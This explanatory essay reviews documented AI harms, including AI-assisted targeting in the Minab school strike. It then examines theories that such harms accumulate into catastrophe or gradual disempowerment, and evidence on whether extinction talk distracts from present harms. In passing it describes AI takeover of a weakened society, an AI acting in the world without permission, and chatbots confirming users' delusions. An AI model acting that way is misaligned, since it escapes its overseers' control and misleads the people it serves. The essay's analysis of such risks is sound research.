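On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published its findings by 26 November, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists,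 mainly at Bloomberg.

The original mistake was an old entry in a US database that still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch by 2018. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, explains that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

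AI entered the process through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 kinds of data and included Anthropic's model Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the platform to identify top-priority targets. Amnesty International USA says Anthropic's chief executive admitted he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets.

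NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays Bloomberg's findings that the school was entered in Maven under its old military label and ended up among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

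Other safeguards were weak too. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the site. The order for an overwhelming attack also left little time for review, as more than 1,000 targets were struck in 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how much to blame AI. Grossman writes that the military bombed the school because it relied too much on AI. Bloomberg itself says that over-reliance on AI "contributed", along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. In March, before those findings, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. It added that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was already on file. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the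 Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

"Contributed" seems the most defensible word. The database would have been just as wrong without AI, and American forces have made terrible mistakes without it, as when a warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. But Maven reduced hours of work to minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice the error, and staff who thought the software was checking the intelligence had less reason to check it themselves. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

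Legal responsibility for an attack doesn't depend on determining how much AI contributed to it. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### What anyone has counted

To compare these harms with a possible catastrophe, one would want to know how many people each has hurt and how much of that harm was caused by AI. The research group Airwars has documented the names and ages of the dead in Minab, as its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes. Few of the other harms have a similar record.

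| Harm | What someone has measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | $25 million taken from Arup | How typical the case is |
| Persuasion by chatbots | Changes in opinion and small donations | Effects on real votes |
| Fabricated election media | Views and advertising money | Votes changed |
| Flattery | Willingness to repair a quarrel | Relationships damaged |
| Companion chatbots | Loneliness and dependence over a month | Effects over years |
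| Suicides after chatbot use | Individual deaths | Whether the chatbot caused them |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Tens of thousands of recognised victims | How many the model led officials to |
| UnitedHealth's denials | A doubled rate of refusal | How many refusals were wrong, and AI's share |
| School strike in Minab | More than 150 deaths | Whether slower human work would have prevented them |

Victims or losses have been counted in the Arup fraud, the Dutch scandal and the Minab strike, but only the fraud clearly depended on AI. Individual stories are still the main support for claims that chatbots cause suicides, that flattery breaks up relationships and that deepfakes have made the public reject genuine evidence, although experiments make the last two plausible.

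The experiments on persuasion and flattery assigned people at random, so they show the AI's effect fairly precisely, which the scandals do not. But the harms they measured were much smaller than those in the scandals, such as a changed number on a questionnaire or a few pence. To measure a serious harm this way, a benefits agency could have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's score, then compare the share of people wrongly accused in that sample with the share in the other cases.

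## Whether present-day harms can add up to a catastrophe

None of the harms documented so far could destroy a society by itself. The Dutch benefits scandal, for example, brought down a government, but voters elected another. Some philosophers and AI researchers nevertheless think that many such harms together could produce a catastrophe without a rogue machine or a coup, and perhaps without any single event that people could have stopped.

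If present-day harms can add up to a catastrophe, concern about one is harder to separate from concern about the other than it seems. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his own fears about AI from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". That distinction fails if the harms that worry Gebru can build up into the disaster he fears.

Three theories describe how present-day harms might add up to a catastrophe. In accumulative risk, harms weaken a society until a shock brings it down. In a polycrisis, harms make one another worse. In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence because companies and governments no longer need them. This could happen even in a rich and peaceful country.

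### From ordinary harms to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that superintelligence could cause "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to human extinction or "cause an unrecoverable decline" in humanity's potential. The accumulative hypothesis is that existential risks from AI result from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which gradually weakens "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

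Resilience here is the ability of connected institutions to absorb a shock and recover. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of 100 units, and each of five lasting harms reduces that capacity by 15. The country can then absorb only 25, so a shock of 30, which it would once have handled easily, could make it collapse. The harms add up this way only if the country doesn't recover between them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, when people rely on AI assistants for many decisions and their mirrors and refrigerators are online. Forgeries and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they know governments are watching them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40%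 of the jobs that existed before 2025. A basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

Society still functions at this point. The collapse then happens in steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
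3. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order.
4. Faults in AI systems that were minor in normal times spread through health care and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. Civilisation collapses, possibly for good.

The middle steps are credible, since a long blackout would disrupt markets and hospitals, and a distrustful population is harder to help. The first and last steps are weaker. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could topple a world that is fragile enough, but an attack on the power grids of three continents at once would be a disaster even in a healthy world. Her example therefore depends less on accumulation than the hypothesis implies.

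As for the last step, civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from Covid-19 within a few years. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, and that version is much easier to defend.

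*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term for a smaller-scale risk, one that develops through a user's repeated exchanges with an AI. Such harm is hard to assess because there may be no single exchange that clearly breaks a rule. Someone whose opinions have shifted over hundreds of conversations may have suffered this kind of harm without civilisation being any closer to collapse.

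### Harms that make one another worse

The philosopher Adam Bales offers a related theory, with more detail about how harms interact, in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He argues that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated wealth, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

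Invented numbers can illustrate the claim about interaction. Suppose disinformation and unemployment would each do 10 units of harm alone, for a total of 20 if neither affects the other. But people who have lost their jobs may be more willing to believe disinformation, and disinformation may prevent a government from agreeing on how to help them. If each unit of harm causes *r* further units in the next round, and so on, the total is 20 + 20*r* + 20*r*² + ..., which equals 20 / (1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1.

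| Further harm that each unit causes (*r*) | Total harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 200 |
| 1 or more | Grows until something stops it |

The strength of the links between harms can matter more than the number of harms. When *r* is 0.5, adding a third harm of 10 units raises the total from 40 to 60, but keeping two harms and raising *r* to 0.9 increases the total from 40 to 200. Nobody has measured *r* for a real society, and it probably changes as people react. A long list of AI harms is therefore weak evidence for a polycrisis without evidence of how strongly the harms affect one another.

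Bales proposes four ways in which harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with other harms:

- Unemployment and inequality create a group of ambitious people who can't get ahead under the existing system. They try to overthrow it, with support from others who feel left out.
- Responding to one crisis uses up the staff and money needed for the next. Covid-19 left Britain's health service with little spare capacity at its peaks, and repeated disasters can also make people give up.
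- Rich people can protect themselves from many harms, for example by using private hospitals, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and what to do about it.

These effects are plausible, and some have happened without AI. The claim that they would lead to an existential catastrophe is much more speculative, as Bales himself says. He illustrates the cost of cyberattacks with WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, less than a tenth of a percent of its annual budget.

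He suggests three routes from there to catastrophe. Power could become so concentrated that a few people, companies or countries keep it for a very long time. Competing groups could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets such as economic growth at the expense of things people care about more, like their wellbeing. Or AI systems could take over a society that is too divided to resist. Here the polycrisis strengthens the older argument about takeover, because an AI would need less power to defeat a weakened society.

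Bales deliberately leaves out ways in which harms can reduce one another. For instance, a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents several other harms. He compares his method to how NASA looks for ways a mission could fail without claiming that it will. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

### Barak's "hot mess" and a path to war

Boaz Barak thinks that if AGI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a combination of this kind, which he calls a "hot mess". The term is broader than "polycrisis" because it covers any bad outcome without one main cause. That breadth partly explains why he considers it the most likely bad outcome, since a category that includes many combinations tends to be more probable than any specific story.

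*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* compares a catastrophe built from smaller harms to the First World War. Nobody intended a four-year global war, but underlying tensions and one trigger produced it. The paper's illustrative scenario begins with job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public anger slows the construction of data centres, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.

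The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, partly because it wants the computing power for itself. From then on, the best AI works only on national security and on improving AI. Rumours about its powers spread, partly because it has acted in the outside world without permission once or twice. China stops releasing open models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and gives in to the temptation to strike first.

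Most of the danger in this story comes from how people react to earlier harms, and the early reactions are easy to understand. The detail about AI acting without permission soon looked less hypothetical, when the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. The final step has less support from history. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew its lead was temporary, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union.

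### When institutions stop needing people

A society could also lose control of its future without a war or a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not run without people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because others need their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

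People earn money mainly by working, and companies compete to sell them what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers receive about 60% of that output. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff will lose business to those that don't. Companies and students will also invest less in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people even less competitive.

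The result might look like prosperity. If an economy grows tenfold while the workers' share falls from 60% to 10%, workers earn 100 units for every 60 they earned before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are richer but have less say. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

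Kulveit and colleagues largely agree with Davidson that governments have less reason to serve citizens whose work and taxes they don't need. They add the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where they think the need for educated citizens helped bring about democracy after about two generations. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to understand without it. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

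Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. This limited the harm they could do, because a community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to fail, and the ideology disappeared with it. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas themselves, an ideology could survive even as it harmed the people who believed it.

An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and social media posts about it ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

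Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence systems have on one another can spread damage as well as correct it. The state can tax AI companies, and voters can keep an eye on the state. But an industry can also use its money to shape laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it makes up for lost wages, but its citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

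This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The argument fails if AI does not replace most human work, and so far AI's effect on employment has been narrow. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline. The August 2026 update put employment of these young workers 19% below that of their peers but found no widespread displacement.

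The method accounts for shocks that affect a whole company, such as a fall in its sales. It is less able to rule out causes that mainly affect junior staff in exposed jobs, for instance if technology companies hired too many young programmers during the pandemic and then stopped.

Other studies have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had not significantly changed earnings or hours in any of these occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had after earlier technologies arrived. The data in both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can work alone for much longer.

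The studies are compatible, because a company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone or cutting pay. That would also fit the prediction that companies invest less in skills they expect AI to replace. It could leave a profession short of people able to check AI's work, but a gap in one age group is a much smaller change than an economy that doesn't need workers.

Rising wages would not rule out a catastrophe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A fall in workers' share of income would not necessarily be a sign of AI's effects, because by some measures that share dropped by several percentage points in the United States after 2000, long before ChatGPT.

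Even if AI replaced most workers, they might not lose their power. Retired people do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, in part because retirees vote and own property. This is good evidence that people can have influence without being economically useful. It is weaker evidence that they would keep that influence if nearly everyone were in that position, because pensioners today live among workers who expect to retire one day and whom the state still needs.

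### Resistance, votes and property

A common objection is that people would fight back long before they lost control. Jedlička (2026) raises it against both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that their scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

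In the numerical example, resistance would lower *r*. If people's reactions prevented 0.4 units of further harm for every unit that occurred, *r* would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and the total from 200 to 40. In the American elections of November 2026, many voters said that AI and data centres had influenced their choice, which suggests that people notice and react.

Jedlička overstates the omission somewhat. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and argues that a society's ability to correct itself weakens as harms accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest too, though they expect AI-equipped police to make it less effective. The machine-breakers are also an awkward precedent. They didn't stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

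His point about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls both its companies and public debate, so AI is unlikely to have the same effect everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push countries towards the same result, because those that limited their use of AI would become poorer and weaker. But European countries have kept expensive labour protections for decades despite competition from countries without them.

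Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safe. Jedlička expects serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost out because of it. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social break that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. If he is right, a quiet slide into powerlessness is less likely, but something like Barak's "hot mess" is more likely.

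Another objection is that people would keep their legal power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues instead that institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, so that citizens still vote but power has moved elsewhere.

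Votes are enough only if people can still carry out what they vote for. A parliament might pass a law to take tax collection back from AI. If experienced officials remain, the change is slow and expensive but possible. If the last of them retired ten years earlier, the country might have to choose, under the same law, between keeping the AI and collecting no taxes that year.

Owners of shares and land may lose power as workers do, even though AI would make their property more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, and over generations. If today's owners kept control of AI, a few people would rule, which is a different danger from humanity as a whole losing its influence.

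### Whether anyone can test these theories

Almost any problem can be described as a step towards collapse. In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers had no job, and unemployment in Germany was at least as bad. Democracy survived in the United States but fell in Germany, and West Germany was a prosperous democracy again within a generation. Someone who called mass unemployment a step towards catastrophe would have been right about Germany, but they could not have worked out from that description which country was in danger or whether the damage would last.

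Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, and she treats the difficulty of tracking harms as a reason to monitor them better. But monitoring helps only if someone can say what level of harm is dangerous, and she leaves the choice of critical thresholds to other work. Without them, no period of stability, however long, would be evidence against the hypothesis that harms can add up to a catastrophe, because the threshold might not have been reached yet.

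Gradual disempowerment has a similar problem, since people could be losing influence while the economy thrives. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a partial definition, under which people are disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. By that standard, handing decisions to AI isn't disempowerment as long as people can change its goals or take the decisions back.

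Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. These would show how much people rely on AI, but a company that follows AI advice on every decision may still be able to stop. A more direct test would be whether voters can raise taxes on AI companies despite fierce lobbying, in countries where workers' share of income has fallen sharply and the government gets most of its revenue from those companies. If they did, it would be strong evidence against the theory.

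Researchers have begun to build more precise models, though on a small scale. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI. Its disempowerment index is what the person could have achieved without the AI minus what they can now expect to achieve, both judged by the person's original goals. If someone could have reached 70 alone but can expect only 55 after years of reliance, the index is 15. A negative index means the AI has helped.

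In the model, growing reliance reduces what people can achieve if they ignore the advice, even though their goals stay the same. The model leaves out the possibility that the AI changes those goals, which the persuasion experiments give reason to worry about. It also doesn't cover a whole society, where influence that one person loses may pass to another.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the social process as a flowchart in which AI becomes capable and widespread, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. The flowchart shows where people could intervene. For example, a welfare system that met those needs would prevent the last step, but it would not restore the influence that Kulveit and colleagues think people would lose along with their work.

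*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for disempowerment, such as the AI confirming a user's delusions or writing personal messages for the user to send unchanged. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and rose over time. Following an AI's advice did not count by itself, since good advice can help people get what they want.

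These cases differ from the permanent, society-wide loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The study suggests how such cases could lead to that loss. If teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well but still outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work may diverge from what people want. This is still a hypothesis, and counting conversations can't confirm it.

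Probabilities are mostly guesses, because there is so little to measure and nobody can yet check them against data. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated in 2024 a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AGI in a way that led to human extinction. The theories are more useful for deciding what to monitor than how worried to be.

### Which present-day harms would matter more

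In all three theories, the importance of a harm depends partly on how it affects people other than its direct victims. In the first two, a harm matters more if it weakens a society's ability to respond to the next one. In the theory of gradual disempowerment, a harm matters more if it makes people less necessary or makes it harder for them to regain control over decisions.

| What is happening now | Accumulative risk and polycrisis | Gradual disempowerment |
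|---|---|---|
| False content makes people distrust real evidence | Matters more, because people can't agree on how to respond to a crisis | Matters more if AI increasingly decides what people read |
| Criminals attack hospitals and power grids | Matters more, because an attack could trigger a collapse | Matters little |
| Young people can't find work in exposed jobs | Matters more if it leads to unrest | Matters more, because fewer people learn the work |
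| Many agencies rely on one company's AI | Matters more, because one fault can disable them all | Matters more if they can't switch back |
| Criminals use a deepfake to rob one company | Matters little unless it becomes very common | Matters little |
| Flattery from a chatbot ends a friendship | Matters little | Matters more if AI replaces human relationships generally |

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats reliance on one AI across critical infrastructure as itself a systemic risk. Such reliance may do no harm until something goes wrong, so someone who counts only present-day victims would miss it.

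A severe harm can also add little to the risk of catastrophe. If a chatbot did contribute to a teenager's suicide, that would be among the worst harms anyone has attributed to AI, but it would barely affect a country's ability to withstand a crisis. Protecting vulnerable users is urgent for reasons unrelated to the survival of civilisation.

The theory of gradual disempowerment can give people a reason to worry even about AI that works well. A tax agency that replaces its clerks with fast, accurate and fair software harms nobody except perhaps the clerks, and most taxpayers would welcome the change. But according to the theory, the change also means that the state needs fewer people, and people are less likely to object the better the software works.

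## Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present-day harms

People who think that present-day harms can build up into a catastrophe have no reason to treat the two as rival concerns, but many critics do, because they think that talking about catastrophe is itself harmful. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to present-day harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, so whether it is true does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

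### One complaint, four claims

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI already poses. Swoboda and colleagues read the editorial as arguing that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. They also find in it the charge that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. That month, Timnit Gebru objected more to the motives of the people who gave the warnings.

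In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender list harms such as wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing. They argue that companies publish pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators away from these harms and towards imaginary dangers.

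Nicholas Grossman's October 2026 essay is milder in that he grants that existential risk deserves some attention, though the headline he gave the argument in Arc Digital omits this. He thinks societies already have proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that apocalyptic fantasies are a "useful distraction" for anyone who opposes those methods.

These critics run together four claims about what catastrophe talk takes away from present harms:

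- public concern, if people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs;
- money, if donors and governments pay for research on takeover instead of work on harms that have already happened;
- legislators' time, if they write laws for machines that don't exist and neglect the ones that do;
- blame, if people think of AI as a force with a will of its own and stop holding companies and officials responsible.

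Each claim needs its own evidence. A survey can test the first but provides no evidence about a foundation's budget. Most of Grossman's examples show that present harms are serious, which isn't enough to show that talk of catastrophe distracts from them. One example is UnitedHealth's alleged use of software to deny care. The company's refusals of post-hospital care doubled between 2020 and 2022, before the open letters of 2023, so the alarm that followed those letters can't have caused the rise and could at most have slowed the response to it.

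The answer also depends on whether "less attention" means a smaller amount or a smaller share. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a week, three about catastrophe and seven about present harms. A year later it runs twenty, eight about catastrophe and twelve about present harms. Coverage of present harms has grown, but its share has fallen from 70% to 60%. A critic of catastrophe talk could cite the smaller share and a defender the larger number, but neither would know how many stories about present harms the newspaper would have run if nobody had mentioned extinction.

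### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues restate the complaint as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table below. The second is that, if it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table's right-hand column gives answers a critic could make. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

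| Alleged effect | Objection by Swoboda and colleagues | What a critic could answer |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Warnings about all-powerful machines may have added to a boom that ChatGPT started |
| Executives dominate policy discussions and ask to regulate themselves | Executives already had power, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play risks down | AI executives may gain further influence by presenting themselves as the people who understand the danger |
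| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically wrong | A company can react to a scandal and still prefer to talk about the future |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | Legislators had already spent months on the bill he vetoed |

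Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always fixed. Someone who starts to worry about extinction may become more interested in what else AI could do. But they concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer who wants to reduce bias might focus on cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

That concession helps the critics, since even a modest distraction could support their complaint. The formal version is also harder to defend than necessary because it asserts all four effects, while a critic needs only one of them to be real and harmful. Much of the evidence against it shows that present harms still receive attention, but the critics' complaint is that those harms would otherwise receive more. Still, the critics are asserting a cause, and most of them have offered little evidence for it.

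### What headlines do to public concern

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to single out a convenient result afterwards.

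The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

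Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p value |
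|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
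| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjusted p values account for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69, and if every true effect were zero, about three would still pass an unadjusted 5% test by chance.

Headlines about extinction made participants more inclined to think that AI could cause it, but mostly left their concern about immediate harms unchanged or raised it slightly. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

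One result does fit the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, just short of statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). But in Study 3, the same rating rose by 0.11 points. The unadjusted p value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for that change, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely among Americans. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, but Study 3 included no Britons, so the experiments can't rule out an effect among them.

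Reading five headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of doomsday stories, so it was not an unexposed comparison. A more basic limit is that ratings don't force people to choose between risks. Someone who gives extinction a 9 can still give bias a 9, whereas a committee with time for only one hearing has to pick a subject. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks, which does force a choice, but the regressions in their article cover only the ratings.

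*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how talk of catastrophe affects institutional agendas, funding and regulation. On the institutional question, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

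Google searches give rougher evidence over a longer period. One analysis that Swoboda and colleagues rely on used data from January 2022 to late 2023 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for AI ethics by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which is a strong assumption for the year after ChatGPT appeared.

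At least one prominent sceptic, Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, has changed his mind about the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said publicly that he had been wrong about it and had thought so for more than a year. He didn't think it had proved true of lobbying either. In his view, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

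### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey designed to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. People can worry about many things but will campaign about only a few, so the survey made them choose. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

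Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and one better message might have raised the average for existential risk. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than calling a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and want to mobilise the public against it, so they weren't looking for a reason to dismiss it. But the result supports their recommended strategy of talking about everyday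 harms.

If the risk of extinction moves so few people, it is unlikely to be distracting them from job losses. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and increased only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides after chatbot use. The finding is a bigger problem for organisations that spend their budgets on warnings of extinction, because they might have won more support for rules by spending the same money on messages about jobs. All this evidence predates September 2026, when the resignation at Anthropic put extinction on front pages, so the ranking could be different now.

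### Where the money went

Early grants don't show that the warnings of spring 2023 made it harder for groups working on present harms to raise funds, though money might seem easier to divert than concern because it is closer to a fixed quantity. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Its grants to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two.

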